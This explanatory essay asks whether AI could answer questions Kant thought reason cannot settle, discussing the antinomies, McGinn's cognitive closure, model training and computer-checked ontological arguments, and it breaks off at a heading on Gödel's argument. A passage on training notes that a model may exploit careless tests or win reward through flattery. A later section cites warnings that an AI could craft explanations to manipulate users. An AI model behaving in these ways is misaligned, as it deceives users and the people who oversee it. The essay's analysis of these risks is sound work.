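# Can AI help answer philosophical questions that human reason has not settled?

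## What Kant meant by a question reason cannot settle

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether the world had a beginning, whether the will is free and whether God exists. They have not agreed on any of these questions the way mathematicians agree on a proof or chemists on the composition of water. Anyone can now put the same questions to a language model, an AI system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and get a fluent answer within seconds. Whether such a system could make progress on them depends on why they are still open. They may just be very hard, in which case a better reasoner would answer them. Or something may be wrong with the questions, or with the idea that proof could answer them, in which case a better reasoner can help only by showing what is wrong.

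The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave the best-known argument for the second view. He began the 1781 preface to *The Critique of Pure Reason* with questions that human reason "cannot decline" and cannot answer, because they "transcend every faculty of the mind". The argument of the book, which he revised in 1787, is stranger than a claim that people are not clever enough, although the sentence reads that way on its own.

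### Where the questions come from

Kant starts from how we ordinarily explain things. A window broke because a stone hit it, and the stone flew because a child threw it. Kant calls a thing "conditioned" if it depends on something else, and he calls what it depends on its "conditions". We can always ask what those conditions depend on, and the natural place to stop would be something that depends on nothing further, which he calls the "unconditioned".

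The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* explains that Kant accepted the instruction to keep looking for further conditions, which scientific inquiry needs. The error is to turn that instruction into the factual claim that, if a thing depends on others, the complete series of things it depends on must already exist. Kant thought this illusion was natural and permanent. It persists even after someone recognizes it, just as a straight stick still looks bent in water.

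The search for the unconditioned leads to three ideas: the soul, the world as a whole, and God. Descartes had argued from "I think" to a thing that does the thinking. Kant replied that the "I" accompanies every thought but gives us no object to study. He also rejected the traditional proofs of God's existence, including the ontological argument, which tries to derive it from the concept of God alone. These objections leave open whether there is a soul or a God. Kant denied only that theoretical proof could give knowledge of them, and he allowed people to believe on practical grounds, as long as they did not present the belief as science.

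### The four antinomies

The trouble with the idea of the world is of a different sort. Arguments about the soul, Kant observed, create an illusion on one side only. About the world as a whole, people can construct seemingly sound proofs of two contradictory claims. He called such a pair an antinomy, and the *Critique of Pure Reason* contains four:

1. The world has a beginning in time and limits in space; or it has neither, and is infinite in both.
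2. Every composite substance consists of simple parts; or nothing simple exists anywhere.
3. Some causes act freely, besides those that follow laws of nature; or everything happens by laws of nature alone.
4. An absolutely necessary being belongs to the world, as its part or its cause; or no such being exists, in the world or outside it.

In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, the chapter on these conflicts, Kant set the opposing proofs side by side and insisted that he had not rigged them. The proof that the world had a beginning starts from the assumption that it had none. In that case, an eternity has passed before the present moment, and with it an infinite series of successive states of the world. But an infinite series is one that nobody can complete by going through its members in succession. So an infinite series of past states cannot have run its course, and the world must have begun.

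If the world did begin, there was an empty time before it, because a thing begins only if there was an earlier time when it did not exist. Nothing distinguishes one moment of empty time from another, so no moment could contain a reason for the world to start then, or to start at all. Therefore, although many things within the world can begin, the world itself cannot, and its past is infinite.

The arguments about space are similar. To think of an infinite world as a whole, one would have to add up its parts, which would take forever. A finite world would have to be related to the empty space around it, but empty space is not an object, so nothing can be related to it.

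Each proof assumes the opposing view and derives an absurdity from it, so the side on the defensive always loses, as Kant remarked.

Both proofs have weak points. The first seems not to account for the fact that an infinite past has no first moment. Nothing had to start from such a moment and work forward to the present, and every past moment is only a finite time ago. One objection to the second proof is that time began with the world, so there was never an empty time before it. Kant knew this objection and answered that it replaces the world we perceive with one that can only be thought, in which "beginning" no longer means coming after a time of non-existence.

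Kant concluded that both sides are wrong. If someone says that every body smells either good or bad, both options can be false, because some bodies have no smell. Similarly, the world must be either finite or infinite only if it has a total size, and Kant denied that it has one. He held that space and time are the form of human perception, and that whatever we meet in them is an appearance. He contrasted appearances with the thing in itself, which is a thing considered apart from how it appears to a knower with our kind of senses and concepts. If the world were a thing in itself, its whole past would already be there and would have to be either finite or infinite. As an appearance, the world extends only as far as we can trace it from its present state back through earlier ones, and we never experience the completed whole.

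Kant leaves us with a rule for inquiry, which is to treat no state of the world as absolutely first and to keep looking for the one before it. On this basis he said that the world has no first beginning, since nobody could perceive a boundary with empty time, but he would not conclude that its past is infinite. On this view, cosmologists who trace the universe back to a hot, dense state about 13.8 billion years ago are following the rule, and it remains legitimate to ask what preceded that state.

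This verdict depends on Kant's doctrine about appearances, which he thought the antinomy independently supported. He argued that if the world were a whole existing in itself, it would be either finite or infinite. The two proofs rule out both, so the world is not such a whole. But this argument works only if both proofs are sound on the assumption that the world exists in itself. A reader who finds a flaw in either proof can keep the ordinary view that the past is real whether or not anyone can trace it. On that view, the question has a true answer, though perhaps nobody will ever find it.

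### Freedom, where both sides may be right

Kant resolved the third antinomy differently. The argument for freedom is that if every cause is an event with an earlier cause, the series of causes is never complete and nothing has a sufficient explanation, so some cause must be able to start a series by itself. The argument against is that such a cause would not follow from any earlier state by a rule, and so would break the orderly connection of events that lets us tell experience from dreaming.

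In the dispute about the world's age, whatever came before a given state is another state in time, so it belongs to the same series. But a cause need not be the same kind of thing as its effect, so an event could have a cause outside the series of appearances. Kant's example of a free act is getting up from a chair. As an event in time, the act has natural causes, and he claimed that if we could investigate a person's will exhaustively, we could predict every action with certainty. The same act might also have a ground in the person's reason, considered as a thing in itself and therefore outside time. Kant pointed out that we judge that a person ought to have acted otherwise, although nothing in the course of nature ought to be other than it is.

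So nature and freedom can both be real, provided that a person is subject to nature as an appearance and free as a thing in itself. This removes a contradiction but does not prove that anybody is free. It also has a serious drawback, because Kant admitted that we can know nothing of this timeless side of ourselves and that the real merit or guilt of our actions stays hidden from us.

### Why more intelligence would not help

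Kant set the limit at possible experience, which covers anything we could encounter in space and time, whether or not anyone has observed it. He wrote that there may be inhabitants on the moon, and that saying so means we might encounter them as our experience advances. Nobody could check in 1781, but the question was still legitimate, and we have since answered it with better instruments.

Better instruments would not settle questions about the world as a whole. Kant asked his readers to suppose that nothing in nature was hidden from their senses. They would still not know whether the series of conditions was finite or infinite, because everything they perceived would depend on something further, and the absolute whole is not itself something they could perceive. An answer would also explain nothing. Assuming that a body consists of simple parts, or that it can be divided without end, would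 not help us account for its behaviour, since we could never experience either. A mind with perfect memory and a million times our speed would have the same problem if it knew objects the way we do.

Kant therefore refused to let philosophers plead ignorance about the world as a whole (A476–484/B504–512, the page numbers of the first and second editions). He accepted that natural science may never answer many of its questions, because the answers depend on things outside us. But questions about the world as a whole concern an idea that we made ourselves, so reasoning must be able to resolve them, at least "critically", by showing what is wrong with them. He compared them to the old problem of finding the exact ratio between a circle's circumference and its diameter in whole numbers, which Johann Heinrich Lambert resolved by proving that no such ratio exists. Even for questions about the soul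 as it is in itself, Kant thought "no answer" could be the right answer, since none of our concepts apply to it.

So progress on such a question does not require a yes or no answer. A person or an AI that found the false assumption both sides share would have done what Kant asked. Kant himself may not have found it, for the reasons above.

Kant tied this limit to a particular kind of mind. The *Critique of Pure Reason* names space and time as the two pure forms of sensible intuition, where "intuition" means the way an object comes directly before a mind. Kant allowed that other thinking beings might have other forms, but said we cannot judge whether they do. He also described an intellect that would know objects without receiving them through senses, and thought it could belong only to God. Some writers have begun to ask which kind of mind a machine would have. Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant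 and Spinoza can teach us about AI* likens the numerical space in which a model represents concepts to Kant's forms. Egginton (2023), in *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, holds that a machine without sensory experience cannot make choices.

### The book that thinks for me

People have to live with these questions in the meantime. Kant imagined someone with no stake in the outcome, who would be convinced today that the will is free and tomorrow, after thinking about the chain of natural causes, that freedom is self-deception. If this person had to act, they would stop wavering and choose principles on practical grounds, which is a kind of choice that someone else could offer to make for them.

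The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* (2010) describes human autonomy as the fundamental idea of Kant's mature philosophy. He stated most directly what this asks of ordinary people in a short essay, *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). It defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from self-imposed "nonage", the condition of a minor who cannot use his own understanding without guidance. Nonage is self-imposed when it is caused by a lack of courage rather than a lack of understanding. Kant's examples are relying on a book to think for us, a pastor to act as our conscience and a physician to prescribe our diet. With these available, he wrote, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay".

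Kant blamed people's failure to think for themselves first on laziness and cowardice, and then on the guardians who take advantage of both. The guardians keep people dependent and warn them that thinking independently is dangerous, though they would learn to do it after a few mistakes. Eventually the dependence becomes second nature. People grow fond of it and really are incapable of thinking for themselves, because nobody has ever let them try.

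Kant held that an officer must follow orders and a citizen must pay taxes. He called reasoning within such a post the "private" use of reason and accepted limits on it. But he thought people must be free to make "public" use of reason, by addressing the reading public as scholars. In that role, an officer may criticise the army and a pastor may criticise the doctrines of his church. Kant completely ruled out a contract in which a council of clergy bound itself and its successors to an unalterable doctrine. He considered such a contract void, even if parliaments confirmed it, because no generation may forbid the next to correct its errors.

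The physician fits poorly on Kant's list, because a patient can see whether a doctor's diet works, and few people would call following it cowardice. In religion, which Kant said was his main concern, people never get such a result. His warning therefore applies most strongly when the person taking advice cannot test it. It applies even when the adviser is right, because someone who relies on a guardian's true opinions is still a minor in Kant's sense.

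### How a language model learns

Testing also matters for machines because of how developers make them. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first feed it enormous amounts of text from books, websites and computer programs, and have it predict each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model would have given the words that actually came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text as true or false. The network learns from both Kant's arguments and his critics', and becomes able to continue either.

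Developers then train the model to answer by showing it examples of good replies. They also ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as a reward. More recently, they have had the model attempt the same problem many times. A program marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Much of the improvement in mathematics and programming has come from this method.

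Automatic marking works best on checkable questions, meaning those whose answers people can test by proof, measurement or later events. A program can compare a sum with the known result, run software against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. It can repeat these checks millions of times at little cost, and the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion or on how well the answer is written. However, a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns the same reward as one reached by good reasoning, and a model may learn to exploit a careless test.

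Nobody has an answer key for "Is the will free?", so developers training a model on the question could write their own view into the marking scheme, or have people or another model judge the replies. Either way, the training pushes the model towards what the judge finds convincing. The judge may be convinced by the truth, or by confidence, flattery or a pleasant style, and the developers cannot tell which from the reward alone.

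Kant drew a similar distinction. He said that a false assertion cannot stay hidden in mathematics, and that experience eventually settles the matter in experimental science. But no experience can expose an error in claims about what lies beyond all possible experience, so we can test only whether those claims can be made to agree with one another. Kant's distinction does not quite match the developers'. What a particular miller ate on a particular morning in 1250 is within possible experience, but nobody will ever check it. Conversely, much philosophical work can be checked: whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a definition is consistent, whether Kant wrote what a commentator attributes to him. A system could be very useful for all of that and still offer nothing reliable on whether the premises are true.

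Several kinds of evidence therefore bear on what AI can contribute. Philosophical argument can show whether Kant's limit, or some other, would hold for a mind unlike ours, but not whether any existing system is such a mind. Machine-checked proof can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Proposals for training systems without known correct answers show what developers would have to assume, but little else until someone tries them. In controlled tests, competent judges can say how good a system's philosophical work seems to them. Surveys of philosophers measure how much they disagree. Agreement among AI models is also easy to measure, but it counts for less if the models all learned from the same text. Experiments on people who reason with AI help can detect changes in their beliefs and in their ability to think without it. Records of everyday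 use show how often people bring such questions to AI and what they ask it to do.

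## Arguments about whether another kind of mind could get further

Kant's limit applies only where no possible experience could bear on a question. Philosophical questions stay open for other reasons as well, and what a machine could add depends on the reason. Five are worth keeping apart:

1. No possible evidence bears on the question, as Kant held about the age and size of the world as a whole.
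2. The answer requires concepts that human minds cannot form.
3. The reasoning that leads to the answer is too long for people to carry out.
4. There is no fact for an answer to state.
5. The parties start from different basic intuitions, and each reasons well enough from its own.

People who agree that a question is open often disagree about why, and the same philosopher may change his mind. Colin McGinn is the best-known defender of the view that some answers need concepts we cannot form. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he did not apply that view to free will, because he thought the concept was incoherent. Vlerick and Boudry report in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that by 1993, in his book *Problems in Philosophy*, he had added free will to his list of problems that have true answers beyond our reach. If his earlier view is right, a clever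 machine should be able to show us where the incoherence lies, but if his later view is right, it might find the answer and be unable to explain it to us.

### Lost evidence, long reasoning and missing facts

In *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, the American philosopher William Rapaport (1982) calls a problem unsolvable in practice if it has a solution that we cannot know, and unsolvable in principle if it has no solution. He gives three practical obstacles. The method may take an impractical amount of time or memory, as with a calculation that lasts 10¹⁰⁰ seconds. The necessary information may have been lost, as when a document is lost. Or the information may be too much trouble to obtain, like the exact time at which he began writing a particular sentence in the paper.

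Faster machines can finish many calculations that no person could, but not one on that scale. A computer a trillion times faster would still need 10⁸⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The cryptographer Wei Dai has compared philosophy to a very long computation, but nobody has written down a procedure that would settle whether the will is free if it ran for long enough. Until somebody does, it is hard to say that lack of speed is the obstacle.

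Machines can also recover evidence that seemed lost. Machine-learning programs have read words inside papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79 and that nobody can safely unroll, but they need traces to work from. Rapaport says the evidence for what happened before the Big Bang may no longer exist, and he admits that he cannot say whether the problem is unsolvable in practice or in principle. Vlerick and Boudry point out that we cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where we are, so an alien in our position would do no better, whatever its senses and intellect; the same limit would apply to a computer.

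If there is no fact to find, the most useful thing anyone can do is prove that. Rapaport's example is the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved between them that the standard axioms of set theory neither imply nor refute the hypothesis. Some mathematicians therefore regard the original question as badly formed, a view Rapaport attributes to mathematicians in general. Others think the hypothesis is true or false and that better axioms would let us prove which. A machine could find results like Gödel's and Cohen's, and Kant would have welcomed them. The proofs do not settle the further philosophical question of whether there are mathematical facts that the axioms leave out.

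### Different starting points

Rapaport was answering Benson Mates, another American philosopher, who thought the traditional problems made perfect sense but had no solution. His reason was that for every definition, premise and step in an argument about free will, somebody says the mistake is there and most others disagree, so no solution comes near general acceptance.

Rapaport replied that general acceptance is a poor test of truth. Physicists accepted Newton's mechanics even though it is not exactly right, and geologists long rejected Alfred Wegener's correct idea that continents move. Rapaport argues that every solution is conditional, in the form "if you accept assumptions A, then S is the solution." For example, someone defending free will may deny that every event has a cause, or say that mental events are less strictly caused than physical ones. Opponents object that this distinction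 between mental and physical events is ad hoc. The defender can always answer with another assumption, but opponents can then reject that one too, which Rapaport compares to moving a knot along a string. He thinks mathematicians depend on assumptions just as much as philosophers do, but have mostly agreed on theirs.

A capable AI could help a lot with problems of this form by tracing what each set of assumptions implies, finding assumptions that nobody had noticed, and showing that two of someone's favourite principles conflict. Rapaport would count this as progress, because we would learn "what premises we have to accept if we want a solution". But a proof that S follows from A gives no support to A. When two people disagree about A, each may learn nothing from a longer list of consequences except what they are committed to.

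Whether a machine could go further depends on what basic intuitions are. If they work like eyesight, some reasoners may see better than others, and a machine could conceivably be one of them, although we would need some way to tell. If they are more like tastes, there is nothing for a machine to see more clearly. Rapaport advises committing to a theory and continuing to question it. He adds that if the reasons on both sides are equal, tossing a coin would not be irrational. A coin toss would not tell us whether we are free, though, and greater intelligence would not make it more reliable.

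### Cognitive closure

A different kind of mind sounds most promising if humans have not settled these questions because they lack the necessary concepts. McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property, and it is closed to a theory if they cannot extend to understanding it. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons are still real. Vlerick and Boudry explain that the definition requires the obstacle to lie in the thinker, rather than in the thinker's location or the thing studied. The obstacle must also be complete and hold in principle, so a shortage of time or money does not count.

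McGinn applied the idea to consciousness. He held that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains why brains produce conscious experience, since otherwise the connection would be a miracle. He thought we could look for P only by introspection or by studying the brain, and that neither could lead us to it.

McGinn argued that introspection shows us pain or the colour red, but not how they depend on the brain. He added that we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have ourselves. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and we would have to grasp what that experience is like to understand the explanation. He concluded that such a theory is beyond us, even if we could somehow explain human consciousness.

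We study the brain through the senses, which present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions. McGinn could not conceive of any spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious, and he cited Kant's view that space is the form of outer perception. He held that scientists form concepts of things they cannot perceive by extending what they have perceived, as when we arrive at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of familiar objects. He also argued that we only ever need further physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain, so such explanations will never introduce the property that would explain why a brain is conscious.

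If this is right, more intelligence of the usual kind would not help. McGinn thought our descendants would still fail, however large their frontal lobes, as long as they got their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. He left open whether the closure is relative, so that some other type of mind could solve the problem, or absolute, so that none could. The only exception he could imagine was a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without drawing on perception or introspection. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) argues for absolute closure, using a thought experiment about a machine that begins with no concepts and builds them all from patterns in its incoming signals. The paper argues that none of these concepts could explain the signals themselves, and that the same would be true of any cognitive system able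 to represent its own signals. This conclusion depends on the assumption that all concepts come from signals in this way.

Language models differ from humans, but probably not in the way McGinn had in mind. Many have no senses, and nobody has shown that any have experiences to introspect on, but they learned their concepts from text written by people who have both. If none of those concepts is suited to explaining consciousness, a system that recombines them probably can't explain it either. A system that formed its own concepts, as mathematicians do, would be a better candidate. It would still need data about consciousness, which at present come mostly from people's reports.

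### Replies to McGinn

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who defended scientific explanations of consciousness, reviewed the book in which McGinn reprinted his argument and called its thesis embarrassing. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) accepted that some phenomena might always be beyond human understanding, but he objected that McGinn had considered only unaided brains. He argued that we could not grasp even long division without pencil and paper, and that language and computers have let us think many things our ancestors could not. McGinn had also written that an explanation would need a level of description that is neither physical nor experiential. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists were already developing one, which describes the mind as something like software.

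Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, took the point about tools further. Physicists collectively understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist understands every detail. People can combine writing, mathematics, instruments and one another's minds in ways with no evident limit. So anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should have to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it. That burden may be unfair, since nobody can survey all possible combinations. McGinn can also reply that a brain scanner only gives us more of the spatial information he considers useless.

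Mathematics is harder for him to dismiss, because he says himself that our mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection. If they aren't, humans already have another way of forming concepts, and he needs to explain why we could never use it to think about consciousness. He says little more than that a mind able to do so would be very different from ours.

Dennett also objected to the comparison with a monkey. A monkey cannot understand a question about electrons or its answer, so "the monkey isn't baffled", he wrote. Consciousness does baffle us, so he asked McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand its answer. McGinn had mentioned children, but they can come to understand the answer as they grow up.

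The demand is reasonable, although it matters less than Dennett suggests. Someone in ancient Athens could have asked what keeps the sun hot, and known that the answer must name a source of heat, without having the concept of an atomic nucleus. Understanding a question means knowing what an answer must do, and a person can know that without having the concepts needed to give the answer. But the Athenian could have learned those concepts with enough schooling, so the example does not show that there are concepts a person could never learn.

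Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing being unable to produce a true theory with having one that never makes intuitive sense to us. They argue that he shows at most that we would find the theory baffling, and then concludes that we could not have it. This is a fair criticism of the passages they quote, which come mostly from his 1993 book, but it applies only partly to his 1989 article. When McGinn says that no spatial property he can imagine would remove the mystery, he is reporting what would satisfy him. But his claim about how scientists extend their concepts does not depend on what anyone finds satisfying, and if it is true, we could not write the theory down.

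### Whether we could use an answer we cannot grasp

Given this distinction, a machine could produce a true theory that people can write down and calculate with but that nobody finds intelligible. Many physicists would say that quantum mechanics is already like this. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces and edges it has, but they probably cannot picture one. We rely on such results because we can test the predictions or follow the proof step by step.

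If we really were cognitively closed to a theory, we would have less to go on. Suppose a machine had the theory of consciousness that McGinn thinks we cannot reach, and told a doctor that an unresponsive patient is conscious because her brain has property P. The doctor could not form the concept of P, so to him "P" would be a label for whatever the machine detects. He could still use the machine as an instrument, as people use smoke detectors without knowing how they work, as long as he could check its results against other patients who later recovered and described what they had experienced. But he would not understand why having P makes the patient conscious.

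We do not find out later whether the will is free or God exists. If a machine gave us an answer to one of these questions that we could neither understand nor test, we would have only its assertion and could not tell whether it was true.

Asking an AI to explain its reasoning in full may not help. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that one could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements. A person could read any line of the tree and still not understand why the network reached its decision. The paper claims that for some decisions no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation, and warns that a system could design explanations to manipulate its users. Simplified explanations are often good enough, as they are for physics students, but somebody has to know what they leave out, and nobody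 would know that for these decisions.

### Knowledge without understanding

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher think that AI is already giving us answers we do not understand. Their book *The Age of AI* (2021) warns, according to a review at Project Syndicate, that AI will challenge the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment. They returned to the subject in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a Wall Street Journal article published soon after ChatGPT's release.

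In that essay they say that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that people could test and teach. An AI system, they argue, distils more text than any human could hold in mind and produces answers by a process nobody can follow, so it "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They add that our cognitive limits may keep us from finding truths in the world's information. They think machines have already gone beyond what humanity knew in a few fields, and they foresee a way of knowing the world that is neither human reason nor faith.

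One of their examples is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had determined many of these shapes by experiment, and the AI system AlphaFold learned from them to predict the shapes of other proteins. Laboratories can test its predictions. AlphaFold was a great advance, but protein shapes had always been within possible experience, like Kant's inhabitants of the moon.

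The same is true of whatever a model finds in its training data. Text records what people have observed, thought and made up, while telescope images and genome sequences are measurements. A machine may detect a pattern in this data that no human would have noticed, but it will be a pattern in things that people or their instruments have encountered. *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective* (2024) observes that models indirectly acquire traces of human acts of thinking because they learn from natural language. These traces presumably include our mistakes. If Kant was right that a natural illusion makes people treat the world as a completed whole, much of the text a model learns from will reflect that illusion.

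People wrote the text and took the photographs that models learn from, so the data have passed through human perception, or through instruments that people built, before a model receives them. The essay in Engelsberg Ideas suggests otherwise. It compares a model's raw data to Kant's thing in itself, because the data are meaningless until the model has processed them. A model can also learn mathematics by trial and error against a proof checker, and so find something that nobody recorded, but Kant never denied that we can have mathematical knowledge.

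All this assumes that Kant drew the limit in the right place. Even if he did, a weaker form of the claim is still possible, because the best theory of data within possible experience can require concepts we cannot form. A machine might therefore get well ahead of us in physics or biology and still be unable to answer questions about the world as a whole. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher make the much stronger claim that if observation creates reality, as they take quantum theory to hold, then rapid observation by machines may alter reality itself. Most physicists would say that a measurement needs only a suitable interaction with a detector, which happened long before detectors were connected to AI systems.

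*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether these systems have knowledge in the full sense. It says they reliably transmit what people have already reasoned out, but cannot justify it and will repeat the errors in badly reasoned text. This seems right for a model that has only learned to predict words. It is less convincing when a model finds a new proof and a separate program checks it. The proof then justifies the result even if the model cannot, though nothing similar could justify a new opinion about free will.

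### Egginton and Rees

Egginton uses Kant to argue that a being whose cognition consisted entirely of instructions could not tell its information apart from a world outside it. If you relived a childhood day exactly as it happened, he says, you would not be remembering it, because remembering requires some distance from the past and relating to it as past. He denies that a machine without senses can choose, because it lacks this distance and, in his view, has already explored every option.

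That last claim is not true of actual programs. A chess program examines only a tiny fraction of the possible games and has to settle on a move without knowing how most of them would end. Egginton also says that nothing in Kant rules out a machine that senses the world and so can choose, but he says that calculating the next word will not produce one. Even if today's systems cannot choose, they might still discover things, since a proof is just as good if the system that found it could not regret the alternatives.

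In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, the philosopher Tobias Rees says he thinks human and artificial intelligence can complement each other, and he is less interested in which is superior. He says that AI finds logical structure in data where we see nothing, and gives us access to places we could not reach alone. But a person still has to live a human life and find their way in it by their own thinking, so an AI "cannot be smart for me". On this view, an AI could take part in someone's thinking about free will, but the person would have to reach the insight themselves.

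Rees also credits AI systems with a "nascent sense of truth", because true statements fit a consistent structure while each error is different. This argument may work for the boiling point of water, but it seems weaker for free will, where the training text contains several well-developed positions and the defenders of most of them have spent centuries making them consistent.

### Limits that moved

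Several famous thinkers have claimed limits to knowledge that others later exceeded, which is some reason to doubt the limits that Kant and McGinn proposed. The strength of that reason depends on what kind of limit each thinker had in mind.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could learn the distances, sizes and movements of the stars but never their chemical composition. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element emits and absorbs light at its own wavelengths, so the dark lines in sunlight reveal which elements are in the Sun. Astronomers soon applied the method to other stars. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of the dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody then knew how to interpret them. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, since machines are good at finding patterns in data we already have. It is not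 much of a precedent against Kant, because starlight reaches us and Kant never said that our senses had reached their limit. Boudry and colleagues list spectroscopy among the tools that extend those senses.

John Locke's view of matter is a harder case for McGinn, who raises it himself. Locke thought our perceptions limit our ideas of matter so severely that we could never have a true science of it. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong, but he too argues from the sources of our concepts to a claim about what we can never understand. Scientists found ways of forming concepts that Locke had not foreseen, and McGinn does not show that there are no more to find.

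Kant held that we know independently of experience that Euclid's geometry is true of everything we perceive, because space is the form of our perception. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published a geometry in which a line has more than one parallel through a point not on it, and later mathematicians proved that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Kant's view is compatible with that result, because he did not think it self-contradictory to deny Euclid. Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) is a stronger challenge to his view, because in it matter curves space and time, and measurements agree with the theory. Boudry and colleagues point out that satellite navigation depends on the theory, even though physicists cannot imagine curved space-time as easily as they imagine a falling apple.

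A Kantian can still say that Euclidean geometry describes how we picture space, but in doing so concedes that human thought, with the help of mathematics, can go beyond the forms of human perception. If so, a machine that lacks those forms may have less of an advantage over us than it seems. The curvature of space can also be measured, so nobody had to go beyond possible experience to find it.

The mathematics of infinity and modern cosmology bear most closely on Kant's first antinomy. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor developed a theory of completed infinite collections, some larger than others. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, an infinite whole is not absurd. But Kant's proof that the world had a beginning was about going through a series one member after another, and the members of Cantor's sets do not follow one another in time. Cantor's theory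 makes an infinite past easier to describe but gives no evidence that there was one. Rapaport makes a similar point about a child who has learned that there is no largest number and still wants to know what it is. Such persistence can lead to the discovery of transfinite numbers, but these probably do not answer the child's question.

Relativity did more to undermine Kant's argument about space. He assumed that a finite world would have empty space around it. In 1917 Einstein described a universe in which space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of the Earth. Such a world has no empty space around it, so Kant's proof that the world cannot be finite in space fails. Measurements could even help settle whether space is finite, because in the simplest models space with positive curvature is finite. So far astronomers have not clearly detected any curvature, and a flat space could be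 finite or infinite. They also cannot check whether the curvature is the same beyond the part of the universe we can see.

The simplest big-bang models have a finite past with no time before it. They give a precise form to the idea that time began with the world, which Kant knew and rejected. But physicists expect general relativity to break down at the extreme densities near the beginning, and some proposed replacements include an earlier phase of the universe. So cosmology has not settled whether the world had a beginning, although it has found consistent possibilities that Kant's proofs overlooked. A machine that is good at mathematics might find more. We would need evidence to choose between them, and there may be none left from the earliest moments.

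## Machine-checked proofs and the arguments for God's existence

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, hoped that people would settle disputes by calculating. He wanted a notation with a symbol for each simple concept and rules for combining the symbols, so that reasoning would become as mechanical as arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed could then take up their pens and say "Let us calculate", and the calculation would expose any mistake.

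Most arguments about Kant's questions are too imprecise for a computer to check, but the ontological argument is well suited to it. Its defenders claim that it needs only concepts and logic, so any flaw should be found in the written argument itself. Logicians and computer scientists have spent more than a decade using computers to check versions of it.

### Provers and proof assistants

Since the late nineteenth century, logicians have had notations of roughly the kind Leibniz wanted, although nobody has found the list of simple concepts he sought. An automated theorem prover takes axioms and a conjecture written in such a notation and searches for a series of steps from the axioms to the conjecture. If the search succeeds, the conjecture follows from the axioms. If it runs out of time, we learn very little, because a longer search might have succeeded.

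A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean, checks a proof supplied by a person or another program. It accepts each step only if it obeys one of a fixed set of rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, does all the checking, so users need to trust only that part. Researchers often add a model finder, which looks for an imaginary situation where the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. If there is one, the conjecture does not follow from the axioms. Proof assistants and model finders can work without a language model.

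### Anselm's argument from one premise

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived. If such a thing existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, namely one that also exists in reality. So it must exist in reality.

In 1991 the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta put Anselm's ontological argument into formal logic using three premises. The first was that we can conceive of something than which nothing greater can be conceived. The second was that, of any two different things, one is greater than the other. The third was that if the thing described in the first premise does not exist, we can conceive of something greater than it. They later gave the argument to a theorem prover called Prover9, and *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that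 the program found a valid proof from the third premise alone.

The shorter proof works because of the phrase "the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived". In the logic it uses, a simple statement about "the so-and-so" is true only if there is a so-and-so to talk about. Suppose that the thing does not exist. By the premise, we can then conceive of something greater than it. For that statement to be true, the phrase must refer to something, and whatever it refers to must be something than which nothing greater can be conceived. This is a contradiction, so the thing exists.

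A doubter will reply that the phrase may not refer to anything, even among conceivable things, just as "the largest number" does not. The original premises addressed this worry explicitly, but the one that remains now has to cover it implicitly. In his slides *Computational Metaphysics*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives the standard example, "the present King of France is bald", and warns against putting such a phrase into a formula before making sure that it is well defined. Oppenheimer and Zalta ended up rejecting the new argument themselves. An argument with fewer premises can be worse if the remaining one is harder to believe without the others. They also had to correct their account of the work. *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (Oppenheimer and Zalta 2017) lists the argument in their original paper and its representation in Prover9 as separate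 arguments.

### Gödel's argument, step by step

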